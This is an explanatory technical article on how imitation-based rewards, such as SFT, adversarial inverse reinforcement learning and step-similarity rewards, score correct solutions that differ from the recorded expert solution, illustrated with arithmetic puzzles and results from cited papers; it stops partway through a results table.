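# How rewards learned from expert solutions treat correct reasoning that takes a different route

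## Many correct solutions, one recorded solution

A language model can learn to solve problems from worked solutions that a person or a stronger model wrote. Most problems have several correct solutions, but the training data usually contains only one of them, and some training methods score a new solution by how closely it resembles that one. Because expert solutions are mostly right, a model trained this way does learn something about solving problems. But it can also learn to avoid correct solutions that look different, and to produce a flawed imitation of the expert solution instead of sound reasoning of another kind.

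Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, call the usual arrangement of training data "one problem, one solution". They argue that a model trained repeatedly on a single solution path learns to converge on it and seldom explores valid alternatives. There are exceptions, such as the mathematics dataset OpenThought3, which has 16 answers for each problem.

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) formalizes the situation with a set of problems, a set of candidate solutions, and a relation R that links each problem x to its valid solutions. A problem can have no valid solution, one, or several. Training starts from pairs (x, y), where y is a reference solution for x. If the expert was right, such a pair establishes that y is valid. It gives no information about any other candidate, so a solution's absence from the data is not evidence against it.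 A reward based on resemblance to y relies on a guess that solutions get worse as they get further from y.

### Two examples

The first example is the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19, which equals 100. One solution adds the numbers in order, with running totals of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 100. Another pairs 1 with 19, 3 with 17 and so on, which makes five pairs of 20. A third uses the rule that the first n odd numbers sum to n squared, with n equal to 10. The steps in these solutions have little in common, but anyone who knows that the answer is 100 can confirm that all three reach it.

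The second example is a puzzle: make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, using each exactly once, with the four arithmetic operations and brackets. Three answers are

- 3 × (6 + 4 − 2)
- 3 × 4 + 2 × 6
- 6 × 4 × (3 − 2)

Suppose from here on that the expert recorded the first solution. The question already gives the number 24, so the conclusion in this puzzle is the expression itself. Someone who compares conclusions with the expert's will therefore reject 3 × 4 + 2 × 6, even though it is equally correct.

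*Answer agreement* tests whether a solution ends in the same final answer as the expert solution. This helps when many routes lead to one answer, since the test treats all three routes to 100 alike. But the 24 puzzle has many acceptable answers, and there the test still rejects correct answers that differ from the expert's.

The number of acceptable answers to a puzzle depends on which answers count as different. NRICH's *The 24 game*, a page for school pupils, gives over 60 ways to make 24 from 4, 6, 6 and 8, but that count includes reorderings such as 6 × 8 − 6 × 4 and 8 × 6 − 6 × 4. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) merges expressions that follow the same logic, so 7 × 5 − 10 − 1 and 7 × 5 − (10 + 1) count once. Each of its 204 puzzles still has at least four kinds of solution after merging, so a single recorded answer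 covers at most a quarter of them.

A maze can have several shortest paths, but the dataset in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) stores only one per maze, so a path that differs from the stored one may be equally short. Fang and colleagues point to drug discovery and writing software tests as tasks where people want several different good answers.

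### How the training methods work

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule for choosing the next action. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe a language model as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the text with that token added. Since the model gives a probability to every possible next token, it also gives a probability to every complete solution.

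*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the policy to give high probability to each token of the expert solution, given the tokens before it. In the 24 puzzle, the recorded answer follows "3 ×" with an opening bracket, while another correct solution, 3 × 4 + 2 × 6, follows it with a 4. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the bracket's probability lowers the combined probability of the other tokens. SFT does not compare the quality of the two continuations. In *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that SFT in general trains a model to imitate a teacher's style and does not treat reasoning as a series of decisions to improve.

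A *reward* is a number that scores a solution, and reinforcement learning changes the policy to make solutions with high rewards more probable. Because the policy generates its own solutions during training, a solution that no expert wrote can also become more probable if its reward is high.

*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common way to do this. The policy writes several solutions to the same problem, and each one's score depends on how it compares with the others. In the notation of *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025), solution i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

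Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in solutions with a negative advantage. A correct solution can therefore become less probable just because another solution in its group scored higher.

A *verifier* is a program or rule that checks correctness directly. Simon and colleagues define it as a deterministic procedure that always finishes and returns 1 if and only if the solution is valid. For the 24 puzzle, it evaluates the expression and checks that each number appears once. Their main example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A proof in Lean is a sequence of commands, each of which changes the list of goals still to prove, and the verifier accepts any sequence that leaves no goals open, whichever route it took. In practice,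 Lean falls a little short of the definition because some commands never finish. An implementation may need a time limit and treat a timeout as a rejection, so a valid but slow proof can fail. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include learned models that estimate correctness. It is safer to keep those separate, because a learned model, unlike a compiler, can be biased toward one route by its training data.

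*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward that would explain expert behavior, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Unlike SFT, which copies the expert's actions, IRL is meant to recover the expert's goal, so the policy can reach it another way. But many rewards explain the same behavior. For example, a reward for expressions that equal 24 and a reward for expressions that begin with "3 × (" both give the recorded answer top marks, but only the first also gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 a high score. One recorded solution per problem provides little evidence for choosing between them. Solutions to other problems help, since an opening of "3 × (" will not fit every puzzle, but they cannot rule out a reward for a habit that appears in all of the expert's solutions.

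Many IRL methods for language models get their reward from a *discriminator*, a second model that learns to tell expert solutions from the policy's own. The reward is a rescaled version of the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert wrote a given solution. The discriminator learns from *source labels*, which record who wrote each solution but not whether it is correct. Some researchers, including Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) in *Escaping the Verifier*, call the discriminator a critic or a judge.

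*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. A policy that always solves the same half of a problem set and never the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a policy that has an even chance on every problem. With four samples per problem, the first policy stays at 50%, while the second reaches about 94% because it fails a problem only if all four attempts fail. Pass@k is therefore useful for noticing diversity collapse, the narrowing of a policy's outputs to a few distinct solutions.

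### Why anyone learns from expert solutions

With a verifier, one could ignore the expert's solution and reward any answer that passes the check, but many fields have no verifier. Cai and colleagues name analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, and attribute the lack to constraints such as hard-to-specify criteria and the wide variation among acceptable answers. One alternative is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer, but that is slow and expensive. Expert answers are often already available in large numbers. Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

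The argument is older than language models. Sun and van der Schaar trace it to robots that learn acrobatic movements and to early self-driving systems, whose designers could record a human driver far more easily than they could write a formula for good driving. Fanconi and colleagues apply it to the individual steps of a solution, because an expert's worked solution is easier to obtain than a carefully engineered score for every token, and hand-made scores often encourage shortcuts.

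Demonstrations also help in some fields where success is well defined. In the board game Go, the reward for winning is clear, but a beginner that plays at random almost never wins, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Sun and van der Schaar note that AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals, used human games to get past this stage. A policy that never solves a hard mathematics problem faces a similar difficulty.

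The first of these reasons also creates a problem for imitation, because the wide variation among acceptable essays that helps make a verifier impossible to write also makes a single recorded essay a poor sample of the good ones. Imitation is therefore most attractive in the fields where the record leaves out the most good answers. By contrast, a short program can check any answer to the 24 puzzle by evaluating it, so nobody needs an expert to train a model on it. Cai and colleagues use a version with numbers from 1 to 50 and treat solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 as the expert's. Researchers use the puzzle because they can check whether an imitation reward judged answers correctly. How far the results apply to essays is a matter of judgment.

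### Who wrote it, which route it takes, whether it is correct

In a typical training set, the expert wrote the recorded solution, it follows the expert's route, and it is correct. A learned reward might track any of these three properties. A reward that tracks authorship or route can still work because most of the policy's attempts early in training have none of the three, so the reward ranks solutions much as a verifier would.

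A solution can easily have some of these properties without the others, though. Suppose the expert summed the odd numbers by pairing. A policy that writes "five pairs of 20, so 110" follows the expert's route but gets the wrong answer. Squaring 10 would give the right answer by a different route. If the policy pairs the numbers correctly in its own words, its solution matches the expert's in both route and correctness but is still labeled "policy". Experts also make mistakes. Simon and colleagues observe that training can run on imperfect reference solutions, and that without a verifier, the quality of those solutions is assumed from where the data came from.

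A small calculation on the 24 puzzle illustrates the problem. It uses a deliberately crude similarity reward, the share of the nine character positions at which a sampled expression matches the recorded one, ignoring spaces. The policy produces four expressions, one of which is the recorded answer with a plus sign where the minus should be. The last two columns show the GRPO advantages under this reward and under a verifier that gives 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise.

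| Sampled expression | Value | Characters that match | Advantage, similarity reward | Advantage, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) | 24 | 9 of 9 | +1.14 | +0.58 |
| 3 × (6 + 4 + 2) | 36 | 8 of 9 | +0.79 | −1.73 |
| 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) | 24 | 4 of 9 | −0.61 | +0.58 |
| 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 | 24 | 2 of 9 | −1.31 | +0.58 |

Under the similarity reward, training makes the wrong expression more probable and both of the alternative correct ones less probable. Rewards from the verifier have the opposite effect in all three cases. Practical imitation rewards are much subtler than a count of matching characters, and some avoid this mistake. But the penalty on different correct reasoning arises in all of them because they use authorship or route as a proxy for correctness, and the reward is wrong for solutions where the proxy doesn't match correctness. A policy produces more such solutions as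 it gets better at finding its own correct answers.

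## How a reward learned from expert solutions scores a different correct one

The character count in the 24 puzzle compared each attempt with a single recorded answer. A discriminator instead learns from many expert solutions which features matter, so it may learn to ignore wording or detect arithmetic errors. But when its training labels record only whether the expert or the policy wrote each solution, its best prediction depends on how often the expert would write that solution compared with the policy. A correct solution can therefore score low if the expert would write it much less often than the policy would.

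### Training on source labels

Fanconi and colleagues used such labels in the first version of their paper, from October 2025. (A later version, called R-AIRL, labels solutions by whether they reach the expert's answer.) They trained policies with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with solutions written by people. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
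2. The expert's solution gets the label 1. All of the policy's solutions get the label 0, including the correct ones.
3. The discriminator, a smaller language model, trains to predict these labels.
4. The *logit* of the discriminator's output becomes the reward, and a GRPO update makes the better-scoring solutions more probable. If D is the estimated probability that the expert wrote a solution, the logit is log D − log(1 − D), which is zero when D is one half and negative when D is smaller.

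The discriminator produces an estimate after every token from all the text so far. If a solution takes an unusual turn early, that turn affects every later estimate, and the reward can stay low even though the remaining steps are sound. Fanconi and colleagues also include the expert's solution in the GRPO group, which they describe as a weak form of SFT.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

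Write p_E(τ) for the probability that the expert produces solution τ to a given problem, and π(τ) for the probability that the policy does. The discriminator trains to make log D large on expert solutions and log(1 − D) large on the policy's. A solution τ contributes

p_E(τ) log D + π(τ) log(1 − D)

to the total. This is largest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which means p_E(τ)/D = π(τ)/(1 − D). Solving for D gives the ideal discriminator

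D*(τ) = p_E(τ) / (p_E(τ) + π(τ)),

and putting that into the logit gives the reward

r(τ) = log p_E(τ) − log π(τ).

The formula does not include correctness. Correctness affects the reward only because a good expert seldom writes wrong solutions, so p_E is small for them. Training on 16 policy solutions for every expert solution makes little difference. If all solutions count equally, this ratio lowers every reward by log 16, and GRPO cancels the shift when it subtracts the group's mean.

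Suppose the expert solves the earlier sum, 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 19, by pairing 90% of the time, while the policy uses the squaring rule more often than pairing. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count each route as one solution and use natural logarithms.

| Route to 100 | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | +1.50 |
| Adding in order | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 | −1.20 |
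| Squaring 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

In a group of ten solutions that matches the policy's proportions, the GRPO advantages are +1.66 for pairing, +0.38 for adding in order and −0.90 for squaring. Adding in order has a negative reward but still becomes more likely at first, because the squaring solutions bring the group's average below that reward. A verifier would give all ten solutions the same reward, so the policy would not change.

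The penalty depends on the policy as well as the expert. If the policy used the squaring rule only once in 1,000 attempts, the reward for it would be log 10, or +2.30, and training would make it more common. All three rewards approach zero as the policy approaches the expert's proportions of 90%, 9% and 1%. Training therefore keeps an uncommon route but pushes its frequency toward the expert's, however reliable the route is.

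A wrong solution can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the expert writes "five pairs of 20, so 110" once in 1,000 attempts and the policy writes it once in 100. The reward for this mistake is log 0.1, or −2.30, well above the −3.91 for the correct solution by squaring. If the expert never made mistakes, an ideal discriminator would give this one a reward of minus infinity. A real discriminator would first have to detect one wrong number in text that otherwise looks like the expert's.

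### How much of the penalty concerns the route

Averaged over the policy's own solutions, the reward in the table is 0.2 × 1.50 + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.5 × (−3.91), or about −2.02. With the sign reversed, this is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the policy from the expert, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ p_E) = Σ π(τ) [log π(τ) − log p_E(τ)].

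The unit is the *nat*, which is used with natural logarithms. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) derives the general result that a policy trained on this reward minimizes this divergence.

A solution τ consists of an answer a and a route z that leads to it. The probability of the solution is therefore the probability of the answer times the probability of the route given that answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the divergence splits into two parts:

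KL(π ‖ p_E) = KL(π(a) ‖ p_E(a)) + the average over the policy's answers of KL(π(z | a) ‖ p_E(z | a)).

The first part of the penalty compares how often the policy and the expert give each answer. The second compares their routes to the same answer. In the example, both always answer 100, so the first part is 0 and the second is the full 2.02 nats. Training can remove the whole penalty without making the policy more accurate.

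As a policy improves, the answer part shrinks and the route part grows. Suppose the only wrong answer is 110, the expert gives it 1% of the time, and correct solutions keep the routes in the table. For a policy that is wrong 90% of the time, the answer part is 3.82 nats, and the routes of its few correct solutions add only 0.20. For a policy that is wrong 20% of the time, the answer part is 0.43 and the routes add 1.61. An imitation reward can therefore be a good guide early in training but later depend mostly on the choice of route. A discriminator that receives only answers, as in the work of Cai and colleagues and in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), leaves the route part out of the reward.

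### Why frequency stands in for quality

IRL is meant to recover the expert's goal, but the reward learned here measures frequency, because many rewards explain the same behavior, as in the 24 puzzle. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and identifies this ambiguity as a key difficulty. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, gives an extreme case in which the reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so that reward "explains" any expert.

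Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a further ambiguity: several optimal policies can account for the same demonstrations. The maximum entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, settles which policy to infer by assuming that the expert chooses at random but favors better solutions. When each action has a certain outcome, as when a model appends a token to a text, the assumption is

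p_E(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)).

Under this model, the reward for a whole solution equals log p_E(τ) plus a constant, so two equally good solutions should appear equally often. The expert in the table pairs numbers 90 times as often as they use the squaring rule, so the model gives pairing a reward that is higher by log 90, or 4.50. The expert may simply have learned pairing at school, but the model has no separate term for habit.

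Fu and colleagues found a related problem in their own method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), which is the source of the logit reward. If the learned reward can depend freely on both the state and the action, its ideal form is the log probability that the expert takes that action. In some of their experiments, such a reward only encouraged the policy to mimic the expert, and it stopped working when the environment changed. They therefore made the reward depend only on the state. That makes sense for a robot in a maze, because you can't tell from its position how it got there. It probably helps much less with a language model, whose state is the whole text so far, including the route.

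Ho and Ermon (2016) proved in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that IRL with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the learned reward, produces a policy that exactly matches the expert's distribution of states and actions. If the goal is only to imitate, one can therefore skip the search for a reward and train the policy to match that distribution directly. Their method, GAIL, does this with a discriminator.

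GAIL and AIRL differ in how they measure the distance between policy and expert. GAIL uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. A common form of its reward is −log(1 − D), which for an ideal discriminator equals log(1 + p_E/π). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives the GAIL and AIRL rewards from their divergences. For the three routes in the table, the GAIL reward is +1.70 for pairing, +0.26 for adding in order and +0.02 for squaring.

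These numbers look less extreme. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) points out that GAIL's penalty for doing something the expert never does is always finite, while AIRL's is infinite with a perfect discriminator. But GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group. In the same group of ten solutions, the GAIL rewards give advantages of +1.97, −0.26 and −0.63, so both alternatives to pairing now become less probable. Limiting the penalty protects the policy from extreme values, but it doesn't make the reward neutral between routes.

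SFT also trains the policy to match the expert's distribution. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that SFT minimizes a KL divergence averaged over the expert's behavior instead of the policy's, so it mainly penalizes the policy for leaving out something the expert does. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, SFT, GAIL and AIRL would all produce a policy that uses each of the expert's routes as often as the expert does.

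### One demonstration per problem

The table assumes that the expert's probabilities are known, but a training set with one solution per problem is not enough to determine them. Taken literally, such data gives the recorded solution probability 1 and every other solution probability 0. The reward for any other solution would then be minus infinity, even if the expert uses it half the time.

Ho and Ermon noted this difficulty in their original work. A finite sample leaves out most of what an expert might do in a large environment, and an exact match would force the policy to avoid everything left out "simply due to lack of data". They therefore replaced the exact match with a smoother penalty. But their experiments used simulated robots, where the expert could demonstrate the same task several times, while in a typical set of mathematics problems the expert solves each problem only once.

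One reply is that the same network scores every problem, so the discriminator can apply what it learns from the expert solution to one problem when it scores another. If the expert solution to a different sum used the squaring rule, the discriminator may accept that rule here too. A varied problem set is a little like a collection of environments, which gives this hope some theoretical support. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for a class of IRL problems, observing an expert who pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about that reward.

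This reply seems right but incomplete, and it probably explains why these methods work at all. The discriminator learns roughly how often experts use a route on problems that look similar, so an unusual route still scores poorly if the policy uses it more often than experts do. A sound method that no expert in the data uses gets no support from other problems, and every correct solution the policy writes with that method enters the discriminator's training set with the label 0.

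*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) argues that the basic mistake is labeling all of the policy's attempts as negative examples. Early in training, nearly all of them fail, so the label does little harm. Later, many succeed, and the discriminator can tell these from expert solutions only by features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in a robot's camera images. In text, the equivalent might be a favorite phrase.

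The method treats the policy's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the mixture consists of successes, the failures' contribution to the loss equals the loss on the whole mixture minus η times the loss on successes. The expert's demonstrations are used to estimate the loss on successes. In tests on a standard benchmark and two robot tasks, the method did much better than GAIL.

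The method would help less with alternative routes, though, because it assumes that the policy's successes look like the expert's. Its ideal classifier estimates the chance of success as η p_E/π, capped at 1. In the example, η is 1 because all of the policy's solutions are correct, so the estimate for squaring is 0.01/0.5, or 2%. The method stops penalizing good copies of the expert but still counts most squaring solutions as failures.

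### What the trained discriminators rewarded

Fanconi and colleagues checked whether their learned reward tracked correctness or only style. For their largest Llama policy, the reward correlated with the correctness of the answer at 0.27, or 0.30 when they discounted the rewards of later tokens. Correlations with formatting were lower. The result was less clear for a smaller Llama policy, where the discounted reward correlated about equally with correctness (0.38), strict formatting (0.38) and giving a whole number as the answer (0.39).

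A reward that penalized unusual routes could still correlate with correctness, because it would also penalize mistakes. Measuring the penalty for unusual routes would require comparing correct solutions with each other, grouped by route. The paper's token-by-token examples have a similar limitation. They show rewards dropping at the first error in an incorrect solution and often staying low afterwards. Fanconi and colleagues interpret this pattern as locating the error, but a correct, unfamiliar step could also produce it.

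Their most informative experiment added flawed copies of solutions by the expert and the policy, with plus and minus signs flipped, numbers changed or the final answer replaced with an earlier figure, and labeled them 0. For the largest Llama policy, training with these copies raised pass@1 from 31% to 49%. The gain suggests that the discriminator had not learned from source labels alone to reject near copies containing an error. Flawed copies of expert solutions also make the route a less reliable clue to the label, because they follow the expert's route but are labeled 0. The copies address only half of the problem, though, because they provide no positive examples of other routes.

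The resulting policies solved between 32% and 71% of test problems at the first attempt. SFT did better than three of the four policies, and GRPO with a reward for correct final answers did better than all four, by 17 to 29 percentage points. Some of GRPO's lead may come from the penalty on alternative routes, but the experiment cannot separate the penalty's effect from other causes, such as the instability of training two models against each other.

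### Matching an expert who varies

Distribution matching can also preserve the variety in an expert's solutions. If an expert used the three routes equally often, the policy in the table would receive a mildly negative reward for squaring, log(0.33/0.5) or −0.41, and positive rewards for pairing (+0.51) and adding in order (+0.11). Training would lead it to use all three equally. A verifier gives the full reward to a policy that pairs numbers every time, so it does nothing to preserve the other routes. The advantage of distribution matching here depends on whether the training data records the expert's variety.

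In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) compared SFT with GAIL and with IQLearn, an IRL method that needs no discriminator. They trained the older Google models T5 and PaLM 2 on summarization, translation and GSM8K. Compared with SFT, IQLearn improved task performance slightly and diversity more. Adding the model's own outputs to the training data increased diversity considerably but barely changed accuracy on GSM8K. GAIL worked with T5 only when training started from an SFT model, and it was very hard to stabilize with PaLM 2.

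These results count against any general claim that IRL narrows a model's outputs more than SFT does. They are weaker evidence about source labels, because the main version of IQLearn trains on expert solutions alone and never labels a policy's solution as negative. The diversity measure, Self-BLEU, is also limited because it scores how much wording a model's outputs share, so it would count two paraphrases of the pairing solution as diverse. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are easy to calculate but may not show how useful the diversity is in later training.

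Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested what the learned reward had captured, using the version of IQLearn that includes some of the model's own outputs. The reward's rank correlation was 0.64 with ROUGE-1 (a count of words shared with a reference summary), 0.43 with BLEU (a similar score for translations), and only 0.17 with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggest that accuracy is harder to learn because it depends only on the final number and ignores most of the solution. The pattern is consistent with a reward that captures resemblance to the expert better than it captures correctness.

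### Step rewards in rePIRL

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each token from expert solutions to 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each problem. Four solutions can cover more routes than one, but they still miss uncommon ones. If the expert had the probabilities in the table, four samples would include adding in order 31% of the time and the squaring rule only 4%.

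The reward model r trains to maximize

E_expert[r(τ)] − log E_π[exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)],

where E_expert and E_π are averages over the expert's and the policy's solutions. The first term raises the reward of expert solutions. The second lowers the reward of the policy's solutions, with more weight on those that have a high reward or that the policy seldom writes. Wu and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to training a discriminator of the form D = p̃/(p̃ + π), where p̃ is exp(r) rescaled so that its total is one. The best p̃ is therefore p_E, and the reward is log p_E plus a constant, just as in the maximum entropy model.

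A correct route that the expert never demonstrated can appear only in the second term, so training lowers its reward whenever the policy tries it. The reductions shrink as the reward falls, because the solution's weight falls too, but the objective raises the reward again only if the network generalizes from similar expert solutions.

The policy's objective is the reward plus β times the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over solutions. With the ideal reward and β equal to 1, the policy would produce solutions in the same proportions as the expert. A smaller β exaggerates the differences between those proportions. At β = 0.5, proportions of 90%, 9% and 1% become about 99%, 1% and 0.01%.

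The actual training procedure avoids much of this by checking answers. Wu and colleagues move the policy's correct solutions to the expert side of the reward model's training data and leave only the incorrect ones on the policy side. A correct solution then counts as a positive example even if no expert demonstrated its route. They also give the policy a direct reward for correctness, weighted 10 to 20 times as heavily as the learned reward. Both measures require a way to check answers, which many fields lack.

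Wu and colleagues introduced the relabeling mainly to stabilize training. Without it, the average score of their 3-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.5% to 31.7%. This is weak evidence about how the reward treats correct solutions that take a different route. Most of the drop came from AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, where the score fell from 10.0% to 3.3%, a difference of two problems. On another benchmark, MinervaMath, the score rose from 27.2% to 31.6%.

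With relabeling, the learned reward did not seem to narrow the policy more than an outcome-only reward did. In a 4-billion-parameter model, average next-token entropy fell from about 0.80 to 0.11 during training, compared with 0.12 when Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct outcomes. But next-token entropy is a rough guide to the number of routes, since a policy can vary its wording a lot while solving every problem the same way.

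## Rewards that measure similarity to the expert's steps

A discriminator has to learn what expert solutions look like. A simpler reward compares the policy's text directly with the recorded solution. It requires no second model and can score each step separately, but any departure from that solution lowers the score. SFT is the strictest form of this comparison.

### SFT and equivalent solutions

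SFT minimizes −log π(y\*), where y\* is the expert solution, so the loss depends only on the probability the policy gives that solution. Suppose one policy answers the 24 puzzle with the expert's expression half the time and with 3 × 4 + 2 × 6, which is also correct, the other half. Its loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Another policy writes the expert's expression 60% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. Its loss is 0.51, so SFT favors it even though it is less accurate.

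This problem came up early in program synthesis, where models learn to write programs from examples of what they should do. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) called it *program aliasing*, meaning that many different programs can satisfy the same specification. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and puts down markers. In their example, one program repeats "put a marker, move, turn left" four times. Another repeats the same actions while the robot's square has no marker. Both turn the starting grid into the required final grid, but SFT penalizes whichever one is not in the training data.

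After SFT on a million reference programs, Bunel and colleagues' model solved 71.9% of the test tasks, but it matched the reference program exactly on only 39.9% of all test tasks. More than two-fifths of its correct programs therefore differed from the reference, and SFT would have penalized them. Bunel and colleagues then continued training with a reward of 1 for any program that gave the right output on every example. The best version solved 77.1% of tasks, while exact matches fell to 32.2%. Another version solved 75.7% but matched the reference exactly on only 8.2%. The reference programs were still useful, because reinforcement learning did not work well without SFT first.

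Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree*, found the same problem in school arithmetic. For example, Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, and Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than Dan. Jessica's total can be written correctly as either 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 or 4 + (5 − 2) + 3. They rewrote the training equations in a standard form, with the numbers in the order they appear in the problem and no redundant terms or brackets. This raised the accuracy of three models by 2.7 to 7.1 percentage points, which suggests that even trivial variation in the targets had lowered accuracy.

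Standardizing has limits, though. It merges reordered versions of one expression, but not 3 × (6 + 4 − 2) and 3 × 4 + 2 × 6, which reach the same answer through different intermediate results. It can also hide the reasoning, as *Graph-to-Tree Neural Networks for Learning Structured Input-Output Translation* (2020) points out. In its example, the original equation adds Jessica's pens (5 + 4) and then the pencils (3 − 2), while the standard form, 5 + 3 + 4 − 2, mixes pens and pencils.

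Another option is to add correct solutions to the data. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, had a model write short Python programs for GSM8K problems during training. They saved the programs that gave the right answer, except trivial variants, and applied the SFT loss to all the saved solutions equally. They also kept the beginning of a failed program if its variable values matched those at some point in a known correct solution. This test ignores wording, but a route with different intermediate values gets no credit.

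For a model with 2.7 billion parameters, pass@100 rose from 35.5% to 44.5%, and the share of distinct programs among 100 samples rose from 20.8% to 30.5%. Pass@1 did not improve. Ni and colleagues had expected this because additional targets mainly make the samples more varied. In this experiment, training on a single solution per problem reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts, but not its accuracy on the first attempt.

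### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

The remedies of Bunel, Ni and their colleagues depend on correct samples, and a policy may produce none on hard problems. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SRL, for this case. SRL still compares the policy with the expert, but one step at a time, and it excludes the policy's private reasoning.

A language model first rewrites each expert solution as numbered steps with short titles. A solution with N steps becomes N − 1 training prompts. Prompt k contains the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, and the policy has to write step k. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, the last step is never a target, so the reward may never check the conclusion.

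The policy begins each response with an *inner monologue*, a draft that can be as long and as casual as it likes, and then writes the step itself. Only the step counts toward the reward,

R = 2M / T,

where T is the combined length of the policy's step and the expert's, and M is the length of the text they share. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and the GRPO update applies to each whole response, including the monologue. Training therefore favors monologues that lead to a step like the expert's, whatever their style. If a monologue leads the policy to take a correct step that differs from the expert's, the response gets a low reward.

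Prompts where all eight responses score about the same give little to learn from, so Deng and colleagues discard them. They also found that training worked better when the prompt included the title of the expert's next step. In the sum of odd numbers, the title might be "Pair the numbers". This specifies the route, so the policy has fewer chances to choose another and lose reward for it.

### The formula applied to the 24 puzzle

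The reward uses a standard text-comparison function from Python's *difflib* module. The function finds the longest run of characters that appears in both texts. It then repeats the search separately on the text to the left of that run and the text to the right, until nothing matches. M is the total length of the runs.

Comparing the recorded answer, `3*(6+4-2)`, with the wrong answer `3*(6+4+2)` gives a longest shared run of `3*(6+4`, which has six characters. To its right, both texts end in `2)`, which adds two more. M is therefore 8, T is 18, and the reward is 16/18, or 0.89.

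The correct answer `3*4+2*6` shares only the run `3*` and a few single characters with the recorded one. When several runs are equally long, the function takes the one that starts earliest in the first text, so the result depends on which text comes first. If the expert's text comes first, the function matches the 6s, which leaves nothing else to match, so M is 3 and the reward is 6/16, or 0.38. If the policy's text comes first, it matches the 4s and then the 2s, so M is 4 and the reward is 0.50. The documentation warns about this with the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other.

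| Expression | Value | Similarity to `3*(6+4-2)` |
|---|---|---|
| `3*(6+4-2)` | 24 | 1.00 |
| `3*(6+4+2)` | 36 | 0.89 |
| `3*(6+4/2)` | 24 | 0.89 |
| `6*4*(3-2)` | 24 | 0.56 |
| `3*4+2*6` | 24 | 0.38 or 0.50 |

A wrong sign and a correct alternative can get exactly the same score, as in the second and third rows. With the lower score for `3*4+2*6`, the four samples in the earlier calculation would get almost the same GRPO advantages as under the crude count of matching characters.

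Real steps are longer than these expressions, so an error lowers the score even less. A step of 200 characters with one wrong digit should score 0.995, while a harmless change of wording can lower the score much more. By default, the function also treats very common characters as junk in texts of 200 characters or more, so scores for long steps can be somewhat erratic.

### Results on hard problems

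Deng and colleagues trained Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They averaged seven scores from four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| SFT on the expert's final write-up | 16.3 |
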